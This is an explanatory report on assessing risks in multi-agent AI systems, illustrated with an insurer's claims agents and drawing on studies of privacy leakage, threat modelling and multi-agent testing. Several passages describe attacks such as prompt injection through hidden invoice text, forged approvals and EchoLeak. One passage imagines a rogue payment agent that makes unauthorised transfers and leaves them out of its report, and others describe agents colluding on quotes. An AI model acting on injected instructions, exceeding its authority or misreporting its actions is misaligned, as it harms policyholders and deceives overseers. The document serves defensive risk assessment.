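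Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, partly by having them protect confidential data such as a salary database. An HR director was allowed to ask for total salary costs, but an engineer who asked about pay cuts was not entitled to the data. Privacy violations increased as the conversations grew longer.

Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of "roughly 40%" for summaries of meetings with several participants. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) by Mireshghallah and colleagues. In each of 20 invented meetings, three people discussed a secret about a fourth, such as a surprise party, before that person joined. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each summarised every meeting ten times for everyone who had attended, and were told to respect privacy. GPT-4 still included the secret in 39% of its summaries and ChatGPT in 57%. GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once for 80% of the meetings.

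The 40% is therefore a result for one model from June 2023 writing a single summary, not a rate for current models or for systems of several agents. In the same study, InstructGPT, an older model, leaked the secret in only 9% of summaries. But it also omitted information that everyone needed in 64%, compared with 10% for GPT-4, so a low leakage rate can simply mean that a model leaves out a lot.

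A single summary also cannot show how leakage changes over time. In a later talk, *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (2025), Mireshghallah reported that leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries when models could use stored data. Reid and colleagues point out that agents may disclose a secret while being helpful, for example by passing on someone's availability or explaining a decision. Even a refusal can reveal something if an agent answers questions about most policyholders' health but declines to answer for one.

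### Leaks that never appear in the answer

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient a correct appointment confirmation, but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent while arranging the appointment. Anyone checking only the confirmation would have missed this disclosure.

Their benchmark contains 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The typical task includes 29 private fields, but the agents need only three of them. The researchers ran each task once with a single agent and once with two, a coordinator and a worker, using five older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in shared memory.

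| Where private data appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | n/a | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | n/a | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The second agent reduced leaks in the final answers but increased the share of runs with a leak somewhere. In 41.7% of all runs, an internal channel leaked data but the final answer did not. Checking only the final answer would therefore miss 61% of the runs that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). The paper describes the 41.7% as the share of violations such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs, including those without a leak.

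Attacks had little effect on how often messages between agents leaked private data. They leaked it in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest attacks. The rate varied much more between models, from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

The 68.8% measures unnecessary sharing, not harm, because both agents belong to the same organisation. The counting rule may also be too strict, since the paper treats all private data in internal messages as unauthorised but elsewhere allows agents to share the fields they need. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In smaller tests without attacks or defences, El Yagoubi and colleagues found internal leaks in only about 30% of runs.

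Sharing private data with outside services is more serious. In a separate test of 100 tasks per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases. For the insurer, this would be like sending a policyholder's whole file to a postcode lookup service.

### Rules for the flow of information

The insurer could prevent both kinds of harm by adding a permitted audience to the provenance label, which records where a piece of content came from. Ordinary software has to keep the label attached through every summary and handoff, because a model can drop it as easily as it can drop a qualifier such as "probably".

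Two rules determine the label of anything an agent writes. If any of the material in its context came from outside the insurer, the new text also counts as outside content. Its permitted audience includes only those who may see every piece of that material. For material with audiences *P(1)* to *P(n)*, this is

*P* = *P(1)* ∩ *P(2)* ∩ … ∩ *P(n)*

The software sends the text to a recipient only if that recipient is in *P*.

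| Content | Source | Permitted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Repair firm's invoice | Outside | Claims team, policyholder, repair firm |
| Policy terms | Insurer | Claims team, policyholder |
| Health note | Outside | Claims team |
| Summary written from all three | Outside | Claims team |

In the earlier example, these rules would have stopped the assessment agent from sending the file to the repair firm. They would have worked even if the agent had paraphrased the health note, because the label depends on what the agent read, not the wording. This is a considerable advantage over filters that search for patterns such as account numbers, because 82% of the leaks detected in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests were paraphrases or other indirect disclosures that such patterns do not match.

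However, the rules also block harmless messages. After reading the health note, the assessment agent could not tell the repair firm "We received your invoice." Separate contexts reduce this problem. If a different agent that has seen only the invoice writes to the repair firm, its message can go to anyone allowed to see the invoice. Separate contexts for each policyholder would also have protected the owner of the first flat, because the agent answering the second owner would not have had the first owner's file.

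The source label needs an exception as well. If outside content could never influence a payment, the insurer could not pay any claims, because every claim starts with a customer's documents. It is safer to let the intake agent read attachments but give it no access to records or payments. The agent returns only an amount, a date and a type of damage from a fixed list. Software checks these fields before passing them on and holds back any free text, which could contain a request for a customer's file. The amount may still be false.

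References can replace many of the remaining values. The payment agent only needs "the account on policy 4471", and software can look up the number when it sends the money, so the agent never sees the number and cannot disclose it. Reid and colleagues recommend this method and a related one in which a planning agent writes a short program to process the data without handling the data. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any transfer to a forbidden destination. Reid and colleagues give no figures for how well either method works. Neither helps much when an agent has to judge the content itself, such as whether a doctor's letter explains a late claim.

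### Measured protection and lost work

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared common defences on a smaller set of tasks without attacks.

| Defence | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard, a safety model from Meta | 6% | 30% |

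The output filter worked almost perfectly where it was in place but had no effect elsewhere. The researchers therefore built an interceptor that checks messages and memory entries between agents and masks any private field the task does not require. In 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because the interceptor masked information that some tasks required.

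At that rate, the interceptor would cause about 47 additional failures in every 1,000 claims. The insurer might accept this if employees can finish those claims by hand. The insurer would also have to write its own list of permitted fields for every handoff, which the benchmark provided. Omitting a needed field would block legitimate work, and including an unnecessary one would allow a leak.

A defence can also restore work that an attack would otherwise prevent. Safin and colleagues added an "observer", a further call to the same model that removes claims of prior approval before the validator reads the researcher's summary. With the observer, the system completed 92.6% of legitimate tasks under attack, up from 50.9%. But the validator also rejected tasks less readily once the forged approvals were gone. It wrongly approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, compared with none before, and the policy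 check had to stop them. The observer can therefore support a policy check but not replace it. It may also work less well against subtler attacks, since these forged approvals were easy to distinguish from clean text.

Stricter separation can also make agents less useful to one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, in which defences that reduced the spread of malicious instructions could impair collaboration. The insurer should therefore run the same ordinary claims with and without each defence, and count the leaks and the claims its agents fail to finish.

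All these controls become weaker when information passes to another organisation. The repair firm's software may ignore the insurer's labels, and the insurer cannot inspect what the firm's agents pass on. Content can also arrive indirectly. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent could add a harmful tool to a public registry, where agents that have never interacted with that agent could find and use the tool. The insurer can treat everything it receives in these ways as outside content, but it can protect its own data only by deciding what to send.

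## Identifying risks before a system is used

The insurer can only control handoffs it knows about, so an assessor looks for risks in the claims system before it handles real money. The assessor first lists everything in the system and compares that list with known kinds of failure. The assessor then examines individual actions and parts, which can reveal problems that no general list of failures contains.

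### The inventory

The inventory has to record the connections the software allows, and a design diagram shows only those the designers intended. The assessor therefore compiles the inventory from configuration files and access rights.

| What to list | In the claims system |
|---|---|
| Agents and copies | Four agents, with three copies of the payment agent after a storm |
| Models and suppliers | The intake and assessment agents run on the same model |
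| Tools | Policy database, email, bank connection |
| Data | Invoices, policies, health notes, account numbers |
| Permissions | Own permissions, inherited ones, and what each agent's requests may cause |
| Handoffs | Sender, receiver, format and content |
| Shared places | Claims folder, long-term memory |
| Outside agents | A policyholder's AI assistant, a repair firm's quoting agent |

Four agents can have 4 × 3 = 12 one-way connections. The design uses four of them: from intake to assessment, from assessment to records and back, and from assessment to payment. The assessor has to check that the software blocks the other eight. If the connection from intake to payment were open, a plumber's "approved for payment" stamp could release money without an assessment.

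A shared folder also connects agents, so blocking messages is not enough. If all four agents can read and write in the claims folder, all twelve connections exist. Adding the two outside agents raises the number of possible connections to 6 × 5 = 30.

Outside agents also change what the insurer can do about a risk. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no common authority. The insurer's own agents belong to the first group, and the agent of a repair firm under contract belongs to the second. A policyholder's assistant also belongs to the second if the policyholder has accepted the insurer's terms and can be trusted to follow them. Otherwise the insurer must treat it as an unknown agent in an open environment. An assessor who assumes that a person is typing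 the claim will put the system in the wrong group.

If a vendor runs an agent on the insurer's behalf, Reid and colleagues treat the two companies as deploying it jointly, so the insurer still has to include it among its own agents.

### From known failures to visible conditions

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues lists six failure modes for agents under one organisation's control:

- *Cascading reliability failures*: one agent's errors spread to others.
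- *Inter-agent communication failures*: agents misread or lose information, or get stuck in a loop of messages.
- *Monoculture collapse*: agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- *Conformity bias*: agents reinforce each other's mistakes.
- *Deficient theory of mind*: an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows, aims at or will do.
- *Mixed motive dynamics*: agents pursue sensible goals of their own, with a poor result overall.

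Mixed motives can arise even among the insurer's own agents. If the assessment agent has a target for closing claims quickly and the records agent has a target for keeping database costs low, both may settle for a superficial search of the policy.

The list is short enough to discuss in a meeting, but it omits permissions and private data, which the report covers separately. It also focuses on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones, and the organisation has to judge how severe each failure would be.

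In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues reclassify some of these entries. They now list shared models and conformity bias as risk factors, and false consensus as the failure they lead to. The newer list is more useful before launch because an assessor can see from the inventory that two reviewers use the same model, but can't observe a false consensus in a system that has never run.

The report names ten risk factors for agents under one organisation. The table applies five of them to the claims system.

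| Risk factor | What the assessor might find | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text handoffs | The intake agent describes claims in prose | Errors and private data spread |
| No check of the overall task | Each agent checks only its own step | The insurer pays a claim its policy excludes |
| Delegation between agents | The payment agent accepts requests from any agent | Confused deputy |
| Information split between agents | No record connects the four agents' logs | Staff can't trace a wrong payment |
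| Agents faster than reviewers | One employee has 500 approvals a day | The employee approves without reading |

Nine further factors apply when agents belong to several organisations. One is that organisations can interpret the same field differently. The insurer may read "completed" as "the repair is finished" when the repair firm's agent means that it has finished the quote. Another is that an organisation cannot reverse an action on its own once money or data has left it. Reid and colleagues describe their lists as selective, so a system with none of the listed factors may still be unsafe.

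For outside agents, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, usefully distinguishes three risks according to the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents can collude, which means cooperating against other people's interests. Collusion is easy to miss in a list of errors because it can happen without any agent malfunctioning. For example, two repair firms' agents could learn to keep their quotes high, and the insurer might take two similar, seemingly independent quotes as evidence of a fair price.

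### Lists of attacks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security flaws, published a list of the top ten security risks for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the final names of the risks, and *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) explains each one. The examples below are invented.

| OWASP entry | In the claims system |
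|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in an invoice makes the intake agent ask for customer files |
| Tool misuse | A crafted request leads the records agent to delete valid files as "old" |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The payment agent pays for an agent that has no authority to approve |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside invoice-reading tool returns hidden instructions |
| Unexpected code execution | The assessment agent runs a program containing an attacker's commands |
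| Memory and context poisoning | A false price list in an agent's memory distorts later decisions |
| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker copies the repair firm's agent card and poses as its agent |
| Cascading failures | One false fraud alert stops every payment |
| Exploitation of people's trust | A confident summary persuades an employee to approve a forged claim |
| Rogue agents | The payment agent makes transfers outside its task and leaves them out of its report |

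OWASP says more than 100 experts helped develop its list of ten risks for AI agents. The list covers attacks on a single agent well, and an assessor can use it to check whether the inventory is missing a tool or a memory store. Its evidence on handoffs is weaker. The announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues links six of the ten entries to named incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which a hidden prompt in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data. It names no incidents for insecure communication or cascading failures, the two entries that concern handoffs most directly, which Sotiropoulos illustrates with scenarios.

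This does not mean such failures are rare. Reid and colleagues point out that public incident databases record only harm that becomes public, so they miss failures that organisations discover and contain internally. Few organisations yet connect their agents deliberately, so there are also fewer chances for such incidents.

An assessor can look for attacks more systematically with threat modelling. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, the usual method is to divide a system into components, identify the trust boundaries between them and list possible threats at each boundary. A trust boundary is a point where material passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. Analysts usually sort the threats into the six STRIDE categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation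 of privilege.

At the boundary between policyholders and the intake agent, someone might file a claim under another person's name (spoofing) or change an invoice (tampering). They might later deny having filed the claim (repudiation), or get another customer's details from the agent's reply (information disclosure). A flood of false claims could block real ones (denial of service), and a hidden instruction could trigger an action that only the assessment agent may order (elevation of privilege).

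OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's catalogue of agent threats to multi-agent systems. It uses MAESTRO, a method that divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying models to the wider community of agents. The analyst examines each layer, then looks for threats that cross layers. For example, a false entry in a price database (the data layer) could change the assessment agent's decisions, which could then affect other companies' agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies gaps in OWASP's categories and draws on research with multi-agent systems to propose additional threats, including some that have not yet caused a known incident.

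Threat modelling focuses on attacks, so it can miss accidental errors. If the genuine intake agent misreads €4,200 as €4,700 and sends the figure over a secure connection, the error fits none of the six STRIDE categories. Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure modes cover many such errors, but they are also general, so the assessor still has to work out where each could occur in this system.

### Losses, hazards and who directs whom

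System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm an organisation wants to avoid. Engineers use it for systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. It builds on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who argued that accidents in complex software systems mostly begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the opening steps to AI agents. The analyst lists the people a system affects, writes down what each of them values, and turns each value into a possible loss. The insurer values its money, while policyholders value prompt payment and privacy. This gives three losses:

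- L1: The insurer pays money it does not owe.
- L2: A policyholder with a valid claim receives too little, or receives it too late.
- L3: Private information reaches someone who has no right to it.

The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For this example, the assessor might choose:

- H1: The system can release a payment without a valid approval (L1).
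- H2: The approved amount or payee does not match the claim (L1, L2).
- H3: An approved claim remains unpaid and nobody knows (L2).
- H4: An agent that writes to outsiders has private data in its context (L3).

The assessor then draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back.

| Who gives the order | Who receives it | Order | Information that comes back |
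|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Assessment agent | Follow these approval rules, or stop | Daily report |
| Intake agent | Assessment agent | Decide this claim | Decision |
| Assessment agent | Records agent | Look up this policy | Answer |
| Assessment agent | Payment agent | Pay this approved claim | None |
| Payment agent | Bank | Send payment | Confirmation or error |

The "None" already shows a risk. If the assessment agent never learns whether a payment went through, it may repeat the instruction in case the first one failed, and the policyholder could receive €8,400 instead of €4,200. Testing the payment agent alone would not reveal this, because both instructions it carried out would be valid.

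Information can also arrive too late to be useful. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough for AI coding agents, given how quickly they act. If the payment agent made four payments a minute, 120 payments could leave the bank in that time. If employees received only a daily report, their order to stop would come even later.

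### Four questions about one payment

For each order in the control structure, the assessor asks whether harm could result from omitting it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or out of sequence, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. That makes four questions for each of the five orders above, or 20 in total. The table shows the four answers for "send payment".

| Question | Harmful case | Requirement | Test |
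|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted? | The payment agent's token expires during the one-day hold, and no money leaves (H3) | Every approved claim leads to a payment or an alert to an employee within two working days | Let the token expire and check that the alert arrives |
| Given? | The payment agent acts on a message from the intake agent, without an approval (H1) | The program before the bank releases money only if the claim, amount and payee match a valid approval | Request a payment without an approval, one with a changed amount and one with a changed account; all must fail |
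| Mistimed? | The plumber corrects the invoice to €2,400 during the hold, but €4,200 still goes out (H2) | Any change to a claim cancels its approval | Change an invoice an hour before the payment is due |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long? | The payment agent crashes after 25 of 40 payments and restarts from the top of the list (H1) | Each payment has a unique number that can be used only once, and a restart completes the list | Stop the agent after 25 payments, restart it and count exactly 40 |

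The last question applies mainly when the agent works through a list or makes repeated payments, since a single transfer is over in an instant. If the insurer pays a policyholder's weekly hotel bill during repairs, stopping too soon leaves the policyholder without a room, while continuing too long wastes money. Each series of payments therefore needs an end date and a condition for stopping early.

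The corrected invoice shows what STPA can add to a check of individual agents. The insurer overpaid by €1,800 even though every part of the system did what its designers asked of it. The assessment agent approved the amount on the invoice it had, the intake agent filed the correction properly, and the payment agent sent the approved amount after the full hold. The program that checks payments before they reach the bank also found a matching approval.

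For each harmful case, the assessor also has to look for causes. An approved payment may not be sent because a token expired, the bank rejected the account number, or an employee suspended payments during an investigation and forgot to resume them. A longer-lived token would prevent only the first of these. The required alert covers all three, as long as the software that sends it does not depend on the payment agent.

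### From requirements to enforceable rules

A requirement such as "do not reveal unnecessary private information" is too vague for software to enforce. Doshi and colleagues illustrate this with a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The user adds an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting with a colleague to make room for it. The agent then emails the colleague and gives the appointment as the reason.

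One requirement was that emails about an event contain only essential details. This was turned into a rule that software can check. Event details must be kept from people who are not attending, and no email may contain data that must be kept from its recipient. A second rule required the agent to notify every attendee immediately after changing an event.

Rules of this kind can block an action, require it, allow it without confirmation, or require a person to confirm it. The insurer could block unapproved payments, require an alert for every failed payment, allow small approved payments automatically, and have an employee confirm large ones. Employees would then have fewer requests to review and more time for each, which matters because people who have to confirm every action soon stop reading the requests.

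Doshi and colleagues checked their rules with Alloy, a program that searches a formal model of a system for violations. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data leaked. With the rules, it found no violation in any sequence up to a set length, and the agent could still move a meeting and inform the participants. However, they tested only a simplified model of one agent with three tools, and had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because a rule about private data cannot protect a health note mislabelled as public.

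### Rating the failures of each part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. For each part, the assessor lists how it could fail and what would happen as a result, then rates each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number, which organisations use to decide what to fix first.

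| Part and failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent omits an exclusion | 5 | 5 | 7 | 175 |
| Intake agent misreads an amount slightly | 3 | 7 | 6 | 126 |
| Assessment agent sends a health note to a repair firm | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Payment agent pays twice | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |

According to the products, the insurer should deal with slightly misread amounts before disclosed health notes. Suppose that a misread amount costs €40 on average, happens in one claim in 50 and goes unnoticed 60% of the time. A disclosed health note costs €50,000, happens in one claim in 10,000 and goes unnoticed half the time. To keep the example simple, assume that either failure costs nothing if someone catches it. The expected loss per claim is then:

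- Misread amount: €40 × 0.02 × 0.6 = €0.48
- Disclosed health note: €50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = €2.50

The health note costs the insurer about five times as much, although the product of its ratings is lower. The ratings only rank failures, but multiplying them treats them as measured quantities. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. In this example, the cost is 1,250 times as high.

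Multiplying the ratings also hides differences between failures. Three ratings from 1 to 10 can be combined in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different products. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 3 for detection scores 60, and so does one rated 2, 5 and 6. The insurer might want to prevent the first at almost any cost and ignore the second.

Detection ratings need particular care in a system of agents. An assessor might lower the rating from 6 to 3 after adding a second reviewer, which halves the product. But the second reviewer may miss many of the same errors as the first, so the real improvement can be much smaller. An error can also become harder to find as it passes between agents, as happened with the false figures in Singh and Pawar's experiment. The assessor should therefore rate detection separately at each handoff.

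A safer procedure is to review every failure with a high severity rating, even if the product of its ratings is low, and to replace ratings with estimated costs and frequencies where data exist. The insurer may have years of records of how often its human staff misread invoices. It will have none for agents that disclose health notes, so it should give that estimate as a range.

FMEA is still a quick way to find weaknesses in individual agents. Its main gap is that it lists component failures and is less suited to risks that arise from how components interact, which is why Carlucci and colleagues chose not to use it for their own analysis. The corrected invoice would not appear in an FMEA table, because no agent failed.

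### What studies of these methods have found

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents in a generic company that develops advanced AI. They constructed the company from public documents because they had no access to a real one's operations. They used a method for early designs to compare the documents' description of control with what a complete system would need, and found about 50 points to resolve.

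The documents described the technical controls in some detail but often did not identify who was responsible for them. They named no person or unit in charge of four kinds of action, including pausing or restricting the agents. They named someone who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally without publishing them. The insurer can easily make an equivalent check. If the control structure shows who can raise the payment agent's limit, it should also show who can lower it.

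The researchers stress that a different analyst could draw the boundaries differently and find other hazards. An organisation can therefore have two people analyse the system separately and then compare their lists. If only one of them found a particular hazard, both may have missed others, which is a reason to keep looking.

Some organisations may want a language model to draft the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built for this and applies STPA to the tool itself. For every order and every question, the tool creates an entry that the model has to fill with a harmful case or a reason why none applies. This stops the model from skipping a question, but it cannot ensure a good answer.

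The analysis revealed risks in the tool. For example, a report could go out before errors are resolved, or someone could alter a system description to steer the result. In an earlier version, two models' results appeared to disagree completely because the models had used different names for the same parts.

The researchers then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of its 29 safety rules appeared in the result. The analysis included 26 rules with a pair of strong models and 15 with a weaker pair. The rules were already in the tool's instructions, so the test measures thoroughness more than discovery. It still suggests that an insurer using a cheap model could get a much less complete analysis without noticing.

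These studies show that analysts can apply STPA to language-model agents and derive specific requirements from it. None of them compares the predicted hazards with later failures in a working multi-agent system, so they do not show how many real failures STPA would prevent.

### Connections and behaviour that appear later

An inventory describes the system only as it was when the assessor compiled it. Agents can open new channels while they work, for example by following a reference that another organisation's agent supplies, and Reid and colleagues list this as a risk factor. Suppose the repair firm's agent replies to a request with a link to a document that other repair firms' agents can also read and edit, and asks the assessment agent to use it for future quotes. The claims system would then have connections that are not in any diagram, so neither STPA nor FMEA would cover them.

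The insurer can reduce this gap by blocking every connection that is not in the inventory and recording each attempt to open one. Repeated attempts may show that the agents need a connection the designers overlooked, which the assessor can then analyse before anyone permits it. Blocking makes the agents less flexible, and it works only on channels the insurer controls, so it would not reveal that two repair firms' agents had started to exchange prices.

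Behaviour that develops over many rounds is harder to anticipate, because each step can look acceptable. Suppose the assessment agent accepts any quote up to 5% above the average of the previous round, and the repair firms' agents learn to ask for the maximum. A €4,200 repair then costs

€4,200 × 1.05^10 ≈ €6,841

after ten rounds. No quote broke the rule, and a test of a single round would find a 5% increase that the insurer had decided to accept. STPA could reveal the problem if the assessor treated "update the average" as an order and considered what happens if it continues too long. But someone has to realise that the average belongs in the control structure. A fixed reference, such as an independent price index, would stop the rise.

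People's behaviour can change gradually too. Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in daily work combine, and concluded that routine variation can slowly weaken safeguards. At the insurer, an employee who approves 1,000 correct payments may spend five minutes on the first and ten seconds on the last, though the control structure would look the same on both days. FRAM can help identify where to watch for such changes, but confirming whether they happen requires data from the system in use.

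Reid and colleagues see a more general conflict between AI agents and conventional risk assessment, which involves listing a system's activities before approving it. Nobody can do this for an agent with a broad task, and many such systems never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. Organisations usually respond by restricting what the agents can do. The claims system suits this approach because it needs only a few kinds of action.

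For agents with broader tasks, Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation could approve each plan an agent proposes instead of approving the agent once. Or it could extend the agent's responsibilities as evidence of good work accumulates, as it might with an apprentice. They add that, unlike an apprentice, an AI agent cannot be held to account for a mistake. If the insurer raises the payment agent's limit after a year of correct payments, a named employee still has to answer for that decision.

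## Measuring risks by testing the whole system

The hazard analysis lists possible failures, such as a payment without approval or a health note sent to a repair firm. To find out how often they happen, the insurer has to run all four agents together, because testing each agent separately leaves what Reid and colleagues call the "single-agent evaluation gap".

### What to record in each run

Suppose a test claim ends with the correct payment of €4,200. The intake agent may still have misread the invoice before another agent corrected the figure, or the payment agent may have paid without waiting for approval. A test claim that ends without payment can also mislead, because a system that refuses every claim never overpays.

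*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame, therefore records six things about each run. The table shows them for a misread invoice.

| Measurement | Question | In the claims system |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Could this failure arise here at all? | The assessment agent relies on the intake agent's figure |
| Anomaly | Did a step go wrong? | The intake agent writes €4,700 |
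| Realised risk | Did an interaction break the rule under test? | The assessment agent approves €4,700 |
| Interception | Did a later step stop the failure? | The program before the bank blocks the payment |
| Harm | Did the failure reach the outcome? | €4,700 leaves the account |
| Task completion | Did the legitimate work get done? | The policyholder receives €4,200 |

Ma and colleagues define an interaction risk as the possibility that a system breaks a rule that matters to the organisation and that an interaction between agents contributes to this. They count a failure only if it meets four criteria:

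- *Boundary*: the tester can name the point where the agents interacted, such as a handoff or a review.
- *Contribution*: the interaction introduced the violation, made it worse, authorised it or failed to stop it when it should have.
- *Effect*: the system really did break the rule at the point the test specifies.
- *Evidence*: recorded steps link the interaction to the effect.

If the evidence is missing, the run counts as unassessed, not safe. The contribution criterion excludes errors that agents only pass on unchanged. If the intake agent invents a figure marked "unconfirmed" and the assessment agent repeats the figure with its label, the error is attributed to the intake agent alone. But if the assessment agent drops the label and someone pays because of its message, the handoff contributed to that payment.

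### Five simulated workplaces

EAIR lists 13 interaction risks and tests five of them, each in a simulated workplace with its own roles, rules and records. The researchers ran every workplace with ten models from a list covering seven vendors. The 1,158 runs include 48 for an extra experiment on authority and 90 that measured how well reviewers worked alone.

| Failure | Runs with the failure | Rate | 95% interval |
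|---|---|---|---|
| Agents together exceed a shared spending cap | 47 of 60 | 78.3% | 66–87% |
| A reviewer names the wrong cause after a claim by a powerful manager | 45 of 120 | 37.5% | 29–46% |
| An email misstates whether a discount was approved or submitted | 38 of 150 | 25.3% | 19–33% |
| Restricted information reaches an unauthorised employee | 70 of 90 | 77.8% | 68–85% |
| A contract goes to a reviewer without the necessary access | 149 of 240 | 62.1% | 56–68% |

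In the spending test, each service agent was allowed to pay a customer up to $20, and all of them together up to $40 a quarter. A simulated customer contacted five agents and did not mention earlier payments. In one run, the customer had already received $40 when the billing agent looked up the total and paid another $10. The next agent saw the $50 total and paid $15 more. The combined payments exceeded the $40 limit even though each one was within the $20 limit.

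In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier total in its context. In one of the 48, the overspending did not meet the definition of an interaction failure. The cap was written in a handbook that agents had to search, and no software enforced it. An insurer that shows its payment agents the day's total without blocking further payments could have the same problem.

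In the authority test, a computer outage had an internal cause, but someone wrongly blamed an outside vendor. A reviewer agent could check the records before publishing its conclusion. Reviewers blamed the vendor in 2 of 120 runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 24 of 120 when it came from a vice president who controlled their staffing and performance ratings. The table's figure of 45 also includes other wrong explanations.

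Reviewers facing the vice president investigated less. They opened no relevant record in 26 runs, compared with 3 for the intern, and 23 of those 26 runs ended with the vendor being blamed. They also closed the incident fastest, in 36 minutes on average compared with 43 to 44 in the other conditions, so an organisation that measured only speed would have given the worst condition the highest rating. The extra 48 runs tested the manager's title separately from the manager's power to affect the reviewer. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher when the manager had that power and no higher when the manager had the title, but with so few runs the effect of power could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

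The discount test began with a finance manager who personally leaned towards a discount that nobody had approved. The first agent's summary dropped the manager's reservations in 137 of 146 cases. A false decision status most often first appeared in a sales record whose status field allowed only four values, none of which fitted the situation. Adding more fields did not help. The final email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with the richer form and in 9 of 30 with the original. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents may take a filled-in approval field as a sign that a review took place. An insurer that uses structured handoffs therefore has a reason to have software fill in the approval field.

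In the disclosure test, an employee asked an assistant agent a legitimate planning question, and the assistant passed it to a specialist with access to the full record. The specialist could ask what the employee was allowed to see, but never did. The researchers had deliberately left out attenuation and other access controls, so the 77.8% figure applies to a system without them.

In the contract test, only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to recognise the most serious defect. It found this defect in 84% of its reviews, compared with 35% for a general analyst. But the coordinator chose reviewers based on their claims about themselves, and the legal reviewer quoted several days for a job due in twelve hours. Relaxing the coordinator's deadline cut wrong assignments from 23 of 30 runs to 6. The contract was approved after the reviewer missed the defect and the summary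 gave no warning in only 6 of all 240 runs. The 62.1% therefore measures wrong assignments, and the rate of harm could be much lower.

No model was safest on every test. GPT-5.6 Terra sent the fewest contracts to the wrong reviewer (4 of 24) but disclosed restricted information in 6 of 9 runs. Llama 3.3 70B disclosed it in only 1 of 9 runs but sent 21 of 24 contracts to the wrong reviewer.

### Fewer failures or less work

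The discount test also shows why task completion needs to be measured separately. The researchers tried two changes that each reduced false emails from 9 to 5 in 30 runs.

| Condition | Emails sent | False | Correct | False share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 9 | 12 | 43% |
| No time pressure | 13 | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| Cautious version wins when records conflict | 21 | 5 | 16 | 24% |

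Without time pressure, agents sent fewer emails, both correct and false, and the share of false ones hardly changed. With the rule for conflicting records, they sent the same number of emails as before, but four fewer were false and four more were correct. An insurer that counted only false emails would have found the two changes equally good. These counts are small, however, and withholding an email can be right when nobody has approved the discount.

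### From a failure to a tested repair

EAIR also includes a procedure for repairing the failures it finds. An auditor agent receives the trace of a run along with the organisation's policies and permissions, but isn't told which risk the researchers were testing. It reports where the interaction failed and how the failure spread, quotes the recorded steps that support this, and proposes a change. Software checks that every quoted step exists. A second agent then edits the workflow, and a third has to approve the edit. None of the agents may change the models, the task or the scoring, because a repair could otherwise succeed by making the test easier.

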